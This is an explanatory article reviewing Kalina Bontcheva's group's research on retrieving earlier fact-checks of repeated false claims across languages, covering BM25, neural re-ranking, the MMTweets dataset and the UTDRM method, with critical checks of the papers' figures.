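# Kalina Bontcheva's research on finding earlier fact-checks of repeated false claims

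## Why fact-checkers need to find earlier fact-checks

Claim retrieval is a language technology task in which a program ranks published fact-checks by how well they match a new claim, such as a sentence from a social media post. A person can then see whether somebody has already checked the claim. A fact-check is an article in which a fact-checking organisation assesses a claim, and a debunk is a fact-check that finds the claim false or misleading.

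Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of computer science at the University of Sheffield, studies the task with Carolina Scarton, Xingyi Song and Iknoor Singh. Singh wrote a doctoral thesis on it under Scarton and Bontcheva. The group focuses on the cross-lingual version, where the claim is in one language and the matching fact-check is in another.

Fact-checkers describe searching for earlier fact-checks as a burden. For *Autonomation, not Automation* (2022), Hrckova, Moro and colleagues interviewed nine fact-checkers at five Slovak, Czech and Polish organisations. One said the "most cumbersome" task was finding out whether anyone had already checked a claim, because most fact-checks come from abroad and the team had to look for English, French, Italian and German ones. In a follow-up survey of 24 European fact-checkers, the need to find earlier fact-checks was more pressing in Eastern Europe and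 among people who work in languages such as Hungarian, Slovak and Czech. The interviewees also regarded other organisations' fact-checks as their most credible secondary source, and sometimes quoted them to show how a rumour had spread.

In *That is a Known Lie*, Shaar, Babulkov and colleagues (2020) defined the task for English as ranking previously checked claims so that those that help verify a new claim, or part of it, come above those that do not. A checked claim can help without meaning the same thing as the new one. For example, they match a line from the 2016 US presidential debates, "Hillary wants to give amnesty", with a fact-check by the American site PolitiFact of the claim that Clinton "wants to have open borders". The two claims share no important words. In a sample of 100 PolitiFact pairs, the researchers judged 48 too different for simple text matching.

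The task goes by several names. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), the description of a shared challenge for research teams, lists "claim matching" and "fact-checked claim detection" beside "claim retrieval". Sheffield researchers prefer "debunked narrative retrieval". A debunked narrative is a false story that at least one professional fact-checker has already debunked. Singh, Scarton and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Language Barriers with MMTweets*, argue that one claim can give rise to many such stories, and that "fact-checked claim" is too narrow a label for them. Singh (2024), in *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Debunked Narratives Across Languages*, makes a slightly different distinction, in which a claim is a specific statement and a narrative joins several claims into a storyline. The term "debunked narrative retrieval" excludes fact-checks that find a claim true, which a fact-checker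 would presumably also want to find.

### How the search works and how researchers score it

The oldest tool in regular use is BM25, a formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query. For a query made of words *q₁*, *q₂* and so on, and a document *d*, the score is

$$\text{BM25}(d)=\sum_{i}\text{IDF}(q_i)\cdot\frac{f(q_i,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q_i,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

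Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the document. IDF is a weight that is higher for words that are rarer in the collection, so "alkaline" counts for more than "people". Dividing the document's length, |*d*|, by the average length, avgdl, keeps long articles from ranking higher just because they contain more words. The constants *k₁* and *b* are commonly set to 1.2 and 0.75. With those values the fraction cannot exceed 2.2, however often a word appears, so the tenth "vitamin" in an article adds very little.

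BM25 cannot detect that "amnesty" and "open borders" belong to the same argument. Embeddings are meant to fix that. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a neural network learns to place texts of similar meaning close together. A bi-encoder embeds the claim and the fact-check separately and measures the distance between them. It is fast because the program can compute the embeddings of all the fact-checks once and store them. A cross-encoder processes the claim and the fact-check together and scores the pair. It is usually more accurate because it can compare each word of one text with each word of the other, but it has to run again for every pair, which means 10,000 runs per query for a collection of 10,000 fact-checks. The usual compromise is two-stage retrieval, in which a fast search picks candidates and a slower model re-orders them.

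Researchers compare such systems with three scores, each from 0 to 1. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on the rank of the first correct result for each query, so it suits a fact-checker who needs only one good match. If a system puts the first correct fact-check at rank 1 for one claim, rank 2 for another and rank 5 for a third, its MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.57.

Mean average precision over the top *k* results (MAP@*k*) takes every correct result into account. For each correct result, the researcher calculates the share of results down to that rank that are correct. The researcher averages these shares for each query, then averages the query scores. If a claim has two matching fact-checks and the system ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75.

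The third score, nDCG@*k*, accounts for degrees of relevance. In its common form, each result gets a grade, say 2 for an exact match and 1 for a partial one, which is divided by the base-2 logarithm of one more than its rank. The score is the sum of these values divided by the sum for a perfect ordering. A system that puts the partial match first and the exact match second scores about 0.86 instead of 1.

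BM25 is surprisingly hard to beat on these measures. When Shaar and colleagues searched the claim statements in their PolitiFact data, it reached an MRR of 0.435, against 0.395 for the best embedding model on its own. Searching the full articles raised BM25's MRR to 0.565, and re-ordering its results using both BM25 and embedding scores raised it to 0.608. On tweets matched to articles from Snopes, a site that checks rumours, the same combination raised the MRR from 0.664 to 0.788. These experiments were all in English, and each used fact-checks from a single organisation.

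### Counting repeated debunks of COVID-19 claims

The Sheffield group based its first case for going beyond English on a count. *The False COVID-19 Narratives That Keep Being Debunked* (Singh, Bontcheva and Scarton, 2021) compared the 10,381 debunks that the CoronaVirusFacts Alliance published in 2020 with one another. The alliance, under the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), included more than 100 fact-checking organisations in 70 countries.

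The researchers first replaced every name for the disease with the word "coronavirus". They then used each claim as a query against all the others, with BM25 for the first pass and a neural model for the second, and kept only matches that the neural model scored at 0.8 or higher. The matching debunk also had to come from a different organisation and have an earlier date.

Of all the debunks, 1,070 (10.3%) had at least one earlier equivalent. For 627 of these, every earlier equivalent was in a different language. India accounted for the largest share of the repeats (19%), and general medical advice was the most common subject (33%).

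In March 2020, fact-checkers in Spain debunked a claim that a diet rich in alkaline foods could eliminate the coronavirus. Fact-checkers in Indonesia and the United States did the same about a month later. The claim was still circulating in September, when a Turkish organisation debunked it, and in December, when a Brazilian one did. The debunks were all in different languages, and the claim moved between Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter, sometimes as text and sometimes as an image. With a good cross-lingual search, the Brazilian fact-checkers could have built on the work others had done over the previous nine months.

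### How much of the repetition was waste

Singh and colleagues conclude that repeated debunking led to "a significant waste of fact-checker resources", but the number of repeated debunks alone is not enough to support that conclusion.

Software produced the matches, and according to the 2021 text, the data "lacks manual annotations". In the revised version in the thesis, Singh writes that the authors checked the matches by hand, but the totals are the same and there is no figure for how many matches they rejected. One published example pairs the claim that aborted fetal cells are in the COVID-19 vaccine with the claim that aborted babies were used to develop it. Evidence about what a vaccine contains does not settle how its makers developed it, so the second fact-checker may well have had new work to do.

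Timing is a bigger problem. In 884 pairs of debunks, the two appeared within a week of each other, and in nearly 300 more they appeared between one and two weeks apart. One debunk can belong to several pairs, so these counts are not a share of the 1,070. If two organisations publish three days apart, the second quite possibly started work before the first published, in which case no search tool would have helped. A tool could save real effort when months separate the debunks, as with the alkaline diet, but such repeats are less common.

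A larger study by other researchers found a similar pattern. In *Lost in translation*, Quelle, Cheng and colleagues (2023) grouped 251,590 fact-checks on all subjects, in 95 languages, by the similarity of their embeddings. They checked by hand the two least similar fact-checks from each of 100 groups, and found that 7 of those pairs did not belong together. Of the links between matching fact-checks, 56% spanned a week or less. Overall, 11.7% of fact-checks matched at least one other. This figure is not directly comparable with Sheffield's 10.3%, because it includes the first fact-check of each repeated claim. Given the average group size of 2.52, roughly 7% of the fact-checks repeated an earlier one.

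The two studies also differ on language. Quelle and colleagues found that about a third of repeated claims crossed from one language to another, while 59% of the Sheffield repeats had no earlier equivalent in their own language. The pandemic was an unusually global subject, which probably explains part of the gap. The alliance's database may explain some more, since its claim statements appear in English even when the article is in Korean or Swedish, making matches across languages much easier to find than they would be from the original posts. Language is not the only obstacle, because fact-checkers also wrote new debunks for the other 443 Sheffield repeats, which already had one in the same language.

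Some of those people will have had good reasons. Singh acknowledges in the thesis that fact-checkers may want to publish their own version, renew an old one or add evidence. A second fact-check can also reach a different verdict. *FACTors* (2025) cites a study of five Brazilian organisations during the 2022 elections, in which 142 fact-checks overlapped and the verdicts agreed in 97. The COVID-19 study assumed that a claim once declared false stays false, which is probably safer for claims about alkaline diets than for claims about elections. In the data of Quelle and colleagues, more than 90% of the fact-checks in a group shared a verdict. Most fact-checks find a claim false, though, so some of that agreement is to be expected.

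So 10.3% is best read as a rough upper bound on avoidable work in that database, and the true figure could be much lower. A search tool would still be useful, because a fact-checker who finds an earlier debunk and decides to write another can use the first as a source.

### The two recommendations

Singh and colleagues make two proposals. Fact-checkers should have a multilingual debunk search, to use before they start on a claim. Social media platforms should adopt the same technology at scale, so that they can warn users who are about to share something that a fact-checker somewhere has already debunked. (WeVerify, a European Union project that built verification tools for journalists, paid for part of the study.)

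The proposal to fact-checkers is better supported, because fact-checkers have asked for it. Volunteers on platforms also seem willing to use foreign-language fact-checks when they can find them. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the scheme through which X users attach corrections to posts, found that 30.6% of non-English notes citing a professional fact-checker link to at least one that publishes mainly in another language.

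The authors' proposal to platforms presumes that people who spread a debunked claim do not know about the debunk. If many of them know and do not care, a warning in their own language will change less than the authors hope. The 2021 data cannot settle this because it records what fact-checkers published, not what users had read.

In the group's next study, *Comparative Analysis of Engagement, Themes, and Causality of Ukraine-Related Debunks and Disinformation*, Singh, Bontcheva and colleagues (2022) collected tweets from February to April 2022 that linked either to disinformation about the war or to a debunk. The 62,882 disinformation tweets drew 15.0 retweets on average and the 16,549 debunk tweets drew 1.8, although the accounts that posted debunks had about three times as many followers. The researchers again found repetition, with 84 of the debunks (18%) closely matching one that another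 organisation had already published. They suggest that platforms could use the machine translation they already offer to match posts with debunks in other languages.

Singh and colleagues ran a Granger test, which checks whether the past values of one series improve the forecast of another beyond what the second series' own past can do. Debunk tweets and disinformation tweets each helped to predict the other. In the fitted model, a sudden rise in debunks came with a brief rise in disinformation and then a decline, which they read as a delayed but real reduction. By the end of 14 days, debunks accounted for around 15% of the model's forecast error for disinformation. This figure measures how far the two series move together, and it does not mean that debunks cut disinformation by 15%. A turn in the war could make both kinds of tweet rise and then fall. The data also leaves out every tweet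 that repeated a false claim without a link, the kind of post a platform would most need claim retrieval to catch.

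## MMTweets: matching tweets to fact-checks in other languages

The Sheffield group built MMTweets (Multilingual Misinformation Tweets), a collection of tweets and the debunks that match them, to test cross-lingual claim retrieval on real social media posts. Singh, Scarton and colleagues (2023) presented the tweets and a first search method in *Finding Already Debunked Narratives via Multistage Retrieval*. The group then rewrote the paper as *Breaking Language Barriers with MMTweets*, which came out in 2025 in the proceedings of a workshop at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. Both papers share one preprint record, so the second also carries the 2023 date.

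Both papers use the same 1,600 tweets, but they train the models differently, label different debunks as correct and search different parts of the articles, so their scores are not comparable. The hardest tweets to match were the English ones in 2023 and the Hindi ones in 2025. Both times the authors suggest that the topics of those tweets are hard for the models. The topics did not change, so the labels and the search method probably matter more.

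### Two rounds of labelling

For the 2025 paper, Singh and colleagues collected 30,452 debunks in 11 languages from the news agencies AFP and EFE, PolitiFact and the Indian site Boomlive. They chose 1,600 debunks from January 2020 to March 2021, favouring those about tweets in a different language from the debunk, and extracted the tweets mentioned in them. This gave them 400 tweets each in Hindi, English, Portuguese and Spanish.

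A tweet that appears in a debunk does not always make the false claim, so twelve student volunteers, three native speakers per language, read and sorted the tweets. In 1,176 tweets, the text stated the false claim. Others made it only in a picture or video, 98 were corrections, and 201 were comments, questions or other remarks. Most earlier datasets had automatically taken tweets from debunks and assumed that they were misinformation, which would have been wrong here for almost one tweet in five. The volunteers' agreement averaged 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

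The second round of labelling dealt with a problem in the 2023 preprint, which accepted only one debunk per tweet as correct. When Singh and colleagues examined 50 failures of the preprint's system, the most common cause (12 cases) was that several debunks covered the same story. For example, AFP and Boomlive had both debunked the story that Cristiano Ronaldo would turn hotels in Portugal into hospitals for COVID-19 patients. A system lost points if it ranked the debunk that wasn't labelled as correct above the other, even though a fact-checker would have accepted either.

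To find the other correct answers, the researchers translated the claim statements of all the debunks into English. An embedding model then retrieved up to seven similar statements for each tweet's claim, and 14 PhD researchers labelled 4,594 of the resulting pairs as exact matches, partial matches or irrelevant. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.5. The final dataset has 4,258 matching pairs of tweets and debunks (2,716 exact and 1,542 partial), or about 2.7 debunks per tweet.

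Singh acknowledges in the thesis that using one model to choose pairs can leave the labels incomplete. If a search system finds a good debunk that this model missed, the debunk has no label and counts as an error. Because the model was an embedding model, the missing labels may lower BM25's scores more than those of its competitors.

The tweet and the debunk are in different languages in 1,809 pairs (42.5%, which the authors give as 43%). In MultiClaim, a much larger dataset by another group, the share is 13%. More than half of the 1,809 pairs match a Hindi tweet with an English debunk. Hindi tweets have almost no matches in languages other than English. The authors see this as a possible gap in fact-checking coverage, but none of their sources supplied articles in Hindi, so the pattern would appear with or without such a gap.

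In 22.3% of cases a debunk already existed when the tweet appeared, and the median gap was 76 days. These are the cases in which a search tool could have helped straight away. For example, an English tweet on 3 July 2020 claimed that Bill Gates was launching implantable chips to track COVID-19, 51 days after AFP had debunked the story in French. (The paper gives the gap as 49 days, but its dates are 51 days apart.) The researchers found every tweet through a debunk that discusses it, and such a debunk normally comes after the tweet, so the 22.3% does not estimate how often false tweets repeat a debunked story.

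### From a Hindi tweet to an English debunk

One of the Hindi tweets reads, in Singh and colleagues' translation, "Now the Prime Minister of Canada sitting on the farmers' dharna!" (A dharna is a sit-in.) The matching Boomlive debunk, which is about an old photo, states the claim as "Justin Trudeau sits in protest in support of the protesting farmers." The tweet does not name Trudeau, and the debunk's title and claim mention neither Canada nor a prime minister. Even with a perfect translation, BM25 would have little more than "farmers" and "sitting" to match.

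The first stage of the Sheffield method is a bi-encoder based on LaBSE, a language model trained partly on translations so that sentences with the same meaning get similar embeddings whatever their language. The model splits the Hindi tweet into pieces of words, computes an embedding for each piece and averages them into one. It does the same for the claim and title of each of the 30,452 debunks. Without needing to translate anything, the program then ranks the debunks by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction.

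LaBSE was not made for fact-checking, so the researchers trained it further on 776 of the tweets. They used 2,360 matching pairs and, as negative examples, ten random debunks for each tweet. Training minimises the mean squared error

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(y_i-\cos(\mathbf{t}_i,\mathbf{d}_i)\bigr)^2$$

where **t**ᵢ and **d**ᵢ are the embeddings of the tweet and the debunk in pair *i*, and *yᵢ* is the label, which is higher for a better match. If the label is high and the cosine low, the error is large, and training moves the two embeddings closer together. The 2023 preprint used a different loss. There the model processed 16 tweets and their 16 debunks at a time, and training rewarded it for scoring each tweet's own debunk above the other 15.

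In the second stage, a cross-encoder, also based on LaBSE, re-orders the top 20 debunks. It can connect "Prime Minister of Canada" directly with "Justin Trudeau", but it cannot raise the rank of a debunk that the first stage placed 21st or lower.

The design goes back to a search system for COVID-19 health information that Singh, Scarton and Bontcheva entered in an international shared task and described in *Multistage BiCross encoder for multilingual access to COVID-19 health information* (2021). The task's collection held 3.75 million web documents in eight languages, which the system searched in three stages. BM25 made the first selection, a bi-encoder re-ordered the top 1,000 documents, and a cross-encoder re-ordered the best 400 of those. Both neural models scored documents sentence by sentence and added up the scores of the three best sentences, giving the best one the most weight.

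In English, 93% of the top five documents in the system's best run were relevant, compared with 59% for the best competitor that also returned 200 documents per query and 89% for the best that returned 1,000. But for searches across languages, Singh and colleagues had to put the query through Google Translate for the BM25 stage. The MMTweets method can skip that stage, and so the translation, because the collection is far smaller.

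### Scores on the test tweets

The researchers tested the method on 400 tweets, 100 in each language, and made sure that no training tweet was linked to the same debunks. For comparison, they machine-translated all the tweets and debunks into English and ran BM25 on the result. They also tried replacing the cross-encoder in the second stage with GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the early ChatGPT, which reordered a list of candidates for each tweet.

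The table gives the MRR from the 2025 paper. The second column, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share of each language's matching pairs in the whole dataset where the tweet and fact-check are in different languages.

| Tweets | Cross-lingual pairs | BM25 on translations | Bi-encoder | Bi-encoder + cross-encoder | Bi-encoder + GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 100% | 0.320 | 0.623 | 0.674 | 0.637 |
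| English | 61% | 0.706 | 0.780 | 0.814 | 0.807 |
| Portuguese | 9% | 0.723 | 0.822 | 0.887 | 0.880 |
| Spanish | 6% | 0.648 | 0.670 | 0.804 | 0.741 |
| Average | 42% | 0.599 | 0.724 | 0.795 | 0.766 |

The two-stage method has the best average, and its MRR for Hindi is more than double that of BM25. The text of the paper mistakenly lists the largest gains over BM25, of 132%, 112% and 110% on three measures, as those for Portuguese. Those percentages fit the Hindi rows of the results. The Portuguese gains are about 35%, 28% and 23%, and the English gains are 22%, 19% and 15%.

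The language difference alone cannot explain the Hindi result, since most matches for English tweets are also in another language and BM25 handles them quite well. The researchers suspect poor translations, which seems plausible. They used a fairly small translation model, with 418 million parameters, and did not try a better one. A good modern translator might close much of the gap.

In the 2025 experiments, BM25 also searched only the claim and title of each debunk, not the full article. In the 2023 preprint, its MRR averaged 0.40 over the four languages when it searched claims alone and 0.67 when it searched the claim, title and full article together. Shaar and colleagues had found a similar benefit from full articles in English. The neural models in the 2025 paper were also limited to claims and titles, so the comparison is fair in that sense, but somebody building a real tool with BM25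 would index the whole article. The two-stage method in the preprint still beat BM25 with full articles, by 0.78 to 0.67, although the differences for English and Spanish were not statistically significant. The 2025 paper has no significance tests.

The choice of language model matters at least as much as the decision to use embeddings. Bi-encoders built on the multilingual models mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa averaged 0.480 and 0.528, below BM25. LaBSE was the best single-stage model on average, but only because of its Hindi score. On the other three languages it averaged 0.757, while mContriever, a model trained for general search, averaged 0.793. The authors report that the two-stage method had the top score in every language and on every measure. This is true except on English nDCG@5, where another bi-encoder scored 0.696 and the two-stage method scored 0.682.

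GPT-3.5 performed nearly as well as the cross-encoder without any training on MMTweets, whereas the cross-encoder had been trained on thousands of labelled pairs. We can infer little from this result about current language models, which are far more capable than GPT-3.5. The paper's case against GPT-3.5 is mainly that it is slow. A search took about 3 seconds with GPT-3.5, 0.41 seconds with the cross-encoder and 0.27 seconds with the bi-encoder alone. A 3-second search would hardly matter to a fact-checker who would otherwise spend an hour looking through foreign websites, but it would matter a great deal to a platform that screens millions of posts.

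BM25 took only 0.001 seconds, apparently excluding translation. The translation model processes 22 sentences per second, according to the 2023 preprint, so translating a tweet of two or three sentences would add roughly a tenth of a second, and BM25 would still be the fastest. In another error, the section on response times labels nDCG@5 scores as MRR, including the 0.669 for the two-stage method.

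### Training without the test language

Labelled tweets exist for only a few languages, so a useful system has to work in languages it was not trained on. Both papers test this in two ways. In the zero-shot test across languages, the researchers train a system on three of the four languages and test it on the other. In the test across datasets, they train it on somebody else's collection of claims and fact-checks and test it on MMTweets.

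In the 2023 preprint, the two-stage method averaged an MRR of 0.78 with full training. When Singh and colleagues trained it only on English claims from Snopes and PolitiFact, with debunks from before 2020, it still reached 0.72. That is a strong result, because the training data contained nothing about COVID-19 and nothing in Hindi, Portuguese or Spanish. When they left the test language out of the training data, the average fell to 0.67, about the same as BM25.

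The scores behind this average vary widely by language. Without Hindi training data, the method scored 0.73 on Hindi, above BM25's 0.62. It tied with BM25 on English and was slightly ahead on Spanish. On Portuguese it fell from 0.89 to 0.60, while BM25 scored 0.76. The authors nevertheless write that the zero-shot models significantly outperform BM25 on Hindi and Portuguese. Perhaps they marked the Portuguese difference as significant and overlooked its direction.

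The drop for Portuguese is odd because the training data included Spanish, a closely related language. LaBSE scored 0.73 on the same tweets with no extra training, so training on the other three languages seems to have lowered the score. The authors do not explain why, and their conclusion that the method transfers between languages "without a significant loss in performance" does not hold for Portuguese.

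The 2025 paper reports better transfer, but shows it only in bar charts, without exact figures. According to Singh and colleagues, models not trained on the test language did worse than fully trained ones in all four languages but still beat several alternatives, including BM25. BM25 was easier to beat than in 2023 because it searched only claims and titles.

The test across datasets used the English Snopes data and five collections from CheckThat!, a series of shared tasks on fact-checking. Three of the collections are in English and two are in Arabic. Models trained on MMTweets itself did best in all four languages, followed by those trained on Arabic, even though none of the test tweets is in Arabic. The amount of data does not explain the advantage of training on Arabic over English, because the Arabic collections are smaller than the English ones from the same years. Shared vocabulary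 does not seem to explain it either. The two Arabic collections score 0.16 and 0.13 on a measure of overlap with the MMTweets test set, and the English ones range from 0.11 to 0.15. Training on English alone may make a multilingual model rely too much on English, but the paper does not test this. For a fact-checking organisation with no labelled data of its own, a dataset in an unrelated language may be worth trying.

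### Near misses and unchecked claims

The tweets come from 15 months of the pandemic, and most are about COVID-19, although the Hindi ones also cover the farmers' protests in Delhi and religious politics. Scores on other subjects could be quite different. The experiments also leave out pictures and video, which carry misinformation in 853 of the 1,600 tweets. In one example from the 2023 preprint, people shared a video of a protest outside the Ohio Statehouse as a protest outside the White House. The text of such a tweet may not be enough to identify the right debunk.

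Near misses are harder to deal with. For a tweet about crocodiles in the flooded streets of Hyderabad, the top results were debunks about crocodiles in Mumbai, Bengaluru and Florida. These are sensible search results, but they do not settle whether the Hyderabad claim is true. The training data may be partly responsible. A random negative example, such as a debunk about vaccines, is easy to tell apart from a crocodile story, so it teaches a model little about telling two crocodile stories apart. But the researchers also tried harder negative examples and saw no significant improvement.

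Neither paper tests what happens when nobody has checked the claim. All 400 test tweets have at least one matching debunk, so a system is never penalised for always returning something. The group calls the set-up realistic because the test tweets' debunks do not appear in training, which prevents the model from memorising answers but does not address this problem. In daily work many claims will be new, and the system would still return a ranked list for each, probably with some debunks of similar claims at the top. A usable tool needs a minimum score for reporting a match, and a test of how often it reports false matches at that threshold. A fact-checker can read a wrong suggestion and dismiss it, but if a platform used the same ranking to put warnings on posts, as the group proposed in 2021, it could label a true report of a crocodile in Hyderabad as false.

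## UTDRM: training a search model without hand-labelled pairs

Labelling pairs by hand, as the group did for MMTweets, is slow, and when a war or an election brings new false claims, there are no labelled examples of them yet. Singh, Scarton and Bontcheva tried to do without such labels in *UTDRM* (*EPJ Data Science*, 2023). The name stands for "Unsupervised Method for Training Debunked-Narrative Retrieval Models".

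UTDRM is based on the idea that every debunk already contains half of a labelled pair, because the fact-checker has written down the false claim. A language model can write the other half by imitating what people might post.

### Writing the imitation claims

Singh and colleagues collected 23,901 fact-checks from Boomlive, AFP and PolitiFact and used two models to generate imitations of the claims in them. They trained the first, T5, a language model that turns one text into another, to produce the fact-checker's claim statement from the title and body of the article. The second, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), needed no training. They gave it only the claim statement and told it to write tweets about the claim that were not fact-checks and had different hashtags. In the main experiments each model generated three imitations per fact-check, 143,406 in all, and ChatGPT's half cost £14.

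One of the debunked claims is "Pondicherry University student found the cure for covid-19." In T5's first imitation, the student cures the disease "by mixing ginger, black pepper powder and honey for five days". T5 could add the recipe because its input included the article. One of ChatGPT's tweets welcomes "a potential cure for COVID-19" and includes a request for readers to keep their fingers crossed. It sounds much more like a real post, but adds no information to the claim statement.

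T5's third imitation credits the cure to a member of parliament instead of a student, but it still went into the training data as a match for the debunk about the student. No person rated the quality of the imitations. The researchers relied on automatic measures of word overlap, which show that T5 stays closer to the original wording and ChatGPT's tweets differ more from one another.

The method generates large numbers of false claims, so the group shares them only with vetted academic researchers who sign a contract. However, the code is public, so anyone with a collection of fact-checks could make a similar set.

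### Learning from the imitations

The second step trains a bi-encoder to place each imitation close to the claim statement it came from and away from others. The wrong answers include hard negatives, which are debunked claims that an existing search model finds similar to the imitation. For the Pondicherry tweet, a hard negative might be a claim about another home remedy for COVID-19. The loss for a batch of *K* imitations is

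$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(\mathbf{g}_i,\mathbf{d}_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(\mathbf{g}_i,\mathbf{d}_j))}$$

where **g**ᵢ is the embedding of an imitation, **d**ᵢ is the embedding of its own debunked claim, and the other **d**ⱼ are the wrong answers. The fraction is the right answer's share of the total similarity, and the loss shrinks as that share grows.

Suppose there are three candidate claims, and the Pondicherry tweet has a cosine of 0.8 with its own claim, 0.6 with the claim about the other remedy and 0.1 with a claim about an election. The correct claim's share is 0.43 and the loss is 0.84. If training raises the first cosine to 0.9 and lowers the second to 0.3, the share rises to 0.50 and the loss falls to 0.69. Pushing the election claim further away would reduce the loss much less. But the paper does not test whether hard negatives help, and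 on MMTweets they had not helped significantly.

Most of the experiments start from a version of MPNet, an English embedding model that its developers had trained on more than a billion examples. One training pass through the imitations takes 10 to 15 minutes on a single graphics card.

### Results on tweets and political speech

The researchers tested the method on seven English datasets. Four match debunks with tweets, and three match them with lines from political debates and speeches. The table gives MRR figures from the thesis. "Untrained MPNet" means MPNet without training on the imitations, and the last column gives the score of the best earlier system trained on labelled pairs.

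| Test set | BM25 | Untrained MPNet | UTDRM (MPNet) | Earlier supervised system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snopes tweets | 0.786 | 0.843 | 0.890 | 0.788 |
| CheckThat! 2020 tweets | 0.878 | 0.925 | 0.961 | 0.927 |
| CheckThat! 2021 tweets | 0.849 | 0.885 | 0.936 | 0.884 |
| CheckThat! 2022 tweets | 0.862 | 0.899 | 0.948 | 0.957 |
| **Twitter average** | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.934 | 0.889 |
| PolitiFact | 0.541 | 0.524 | 0.627 | 0.608 |
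| CheckThat! 2021 debates | 0.377 | 0.333 | 0.422 | 0.350 |
| CheckThat! 2022 debates | 0.419 | 0.374 | 0.467 | 0.475 |
| **Political average** | 0.446 | 0.410 | 0.505 | 0.478 |

On the Twitter sets, UTDRM puts a correct debunk first for about 90% of tweets, compared with 84% for untrained MPNet. On the political sets, it does so for only 42% of claims. It still beats BM25 there, but untrained MPNet does not.

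The MRR score for BM25 on Snopes must be wrong. According to the same results, BM25 ranked the right debunk first for 55.7% of the tweets, so its MRR could not exceed 0.779 even if it had ranked the right one second for all the others. The error overstates BM25's performance, so it does not weaken the case for UTDRM.

UTDRM has a higher MRR than the supervised systems on five of the seven sets. This is impressive, but it does not show that imitation pairs are as good as real ones, because the older systems used other language models and untrained MPNet already matches them on Twitter (0.888 to 0.889). I'd want to see MPNet trained on real pairs compared with MPNet trained on imitations, which the paper does not include.

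A better test of the imitations uses a smaller model, a compressed version of RoBERTa. Singh and colleagues trained it once on their imitations and once on random sentences from the same fact-checks, paired with the claim statements. The generated claims added something beyond the text of the articles, since training on them gave an MRR of 0.865 on Twitter and 0.461 on political claims, compared with 0.804 and 0.412 for the random sentences.

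### How far it avoids labels

UTDRM needs no labelled pairs for training, but the researchers used some to tune the learning rate, batch size and number of passes by hand. These pairs came from each dataset's validation set. They also chose six imitations per fact-check because that gave the best results, and the results they report for this choice are test scores. The effect is probably small, since anything from 2 to 20 imitations gives a Twitter average between 0.927 and 0.934. Still, someone starting in a field with no labels would have to guess these settings or borrow them.

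The paper's comparison of the two generators is less convincing. According to the main text, training on claims from T5 or ChatGPT alone generally gives lower scores than mixing them. The appendix supports this for ChatGPT, but not for T5. With six generated claims per fact-check, T5 alone averages 0.935 on Twitter and 0.518 on political claims. The mixture scores 0.934 and 0.505, and ChatGPT alone 0.928 and 0.488. The differences are small and the paper has no significance tests, but these scores don't suggest that ChatGPT's contribution was worth £14. Perhaps the details that T5 takes from the articles help more than realistic hashtags.

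Singh and colleagues also say that UTDRM can adapt to new topics in real time by generating claims from fact-checks as they come in. Retraining would certainly be quick and cheap, but no experiment withholds a topic and adds it later, so this benefit is untested. Results with smaller collections are a reason for caution, because with only 1,000 fact-checks, UTDRM averages 0.885 on Twitter, slightly below untrained MPNet. A new topic will have far fewer than 1,000 fact-checks in its first week, although they would join a large existing collection.

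The tests may understate how well the method would work in practice. To avoid leaks, the researchers removed training fact-checks whose claim statements closely resembled those in the test data. A fact-checking organisation would have no reason to do that and could generate imitations from the same debunks it wants to search.

### ChatGPT and LLaMA 2 as re-rankers

A large language model can also rank debunks directly. The researchers gave a claim and a list of candidate debunks to ChatGPT and to LLaMA 2, a 13-billion-parameter open model from Meta, and asked each model to sort the list by relevance. The models re-ordered the top 100 results from BM25 or the top 20 from UTDRM. They could sort only 20 at a time, so a list of 100 took nine overlapping rounds.

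| System | Twitter MRR | Political MRR | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + LLaMA 2 | 0.764 | 0.354 | 80 |
| BM25 + ChatGPT | 0.900 | 0.513 | 50 |
| UTDRM + LLaMA 2 | 0.836 | 0.410 | 8 |
| UTDRM + ChatGPT | 0.931 | 0.533 | 5 |
| UTDRM alone | 0.934 | 0.505 | 0.04 |

These averages are recalculated from the scores for each dataset, because several of the printed Twitter averages do not match them. For UTDRM with ChatGPT, for example, the paper prints 0.925. (The Snopes score for BM25 with ChatGPT is also impossibly high, so the 0.900 is too generous.)

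LLaMA 2 made the rankings worse. ChatGPT made almost no difference on Twitter but added nearly three points on political claims. BM25 with ChatGPT, which involves no training, slightly outscored UTDRM on the political sets. The authors again prefer UTDRM alone, the faster system, but a fact-checker with a difficult line from a debate could easily wait five seconds for the slower one.

### Fifty failures

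Singh and colleagues read 50 cases from the Snopes and PolitiFact sets to see why UTDRM had not ranked the labelled debunk first. In 19 of them, several debunks fitted the claim but only one was labelled as correct, the same labelling fault as in the MMTweets preprint.

Another 16 were near misses. In one, the claim was that Governor Chris Christie had endorsed many of Barack Obama's ideas, such as gun control and the appointment of Sonia Sotomayor to the Supreme Court, but the top result was about the two men sharing views on gay marriage. The authors suspect that some imitations are only loosely related to the debunked claim and so teach the model to accept loose matches.

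The remaining 15 claims lacked context. One PolitiFact query is just "very few children". Another is a tweet saying that Botswana had condemned remarks by President Trump, with the remarks in an attached image. A text search could hardly find the right fact-check for either. Fragments like the first probably partly explain the low scores on political speech, where a sentence often depends on the one before it.

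### Swapping the names

False stories often come back with new names. Fact-checkers have debunked the crocodile story for Patna and Aligarh too. To prepare the model for such cases, the researchers propose "entity inoculation", in which a program replaces a random name in an imitation claim with another random name. If the Pondicherry student became a student from Oslo, for example, the model would still have to match the claim with the Pondicherry debunk. Training on many such examples should make the model rely less on names.

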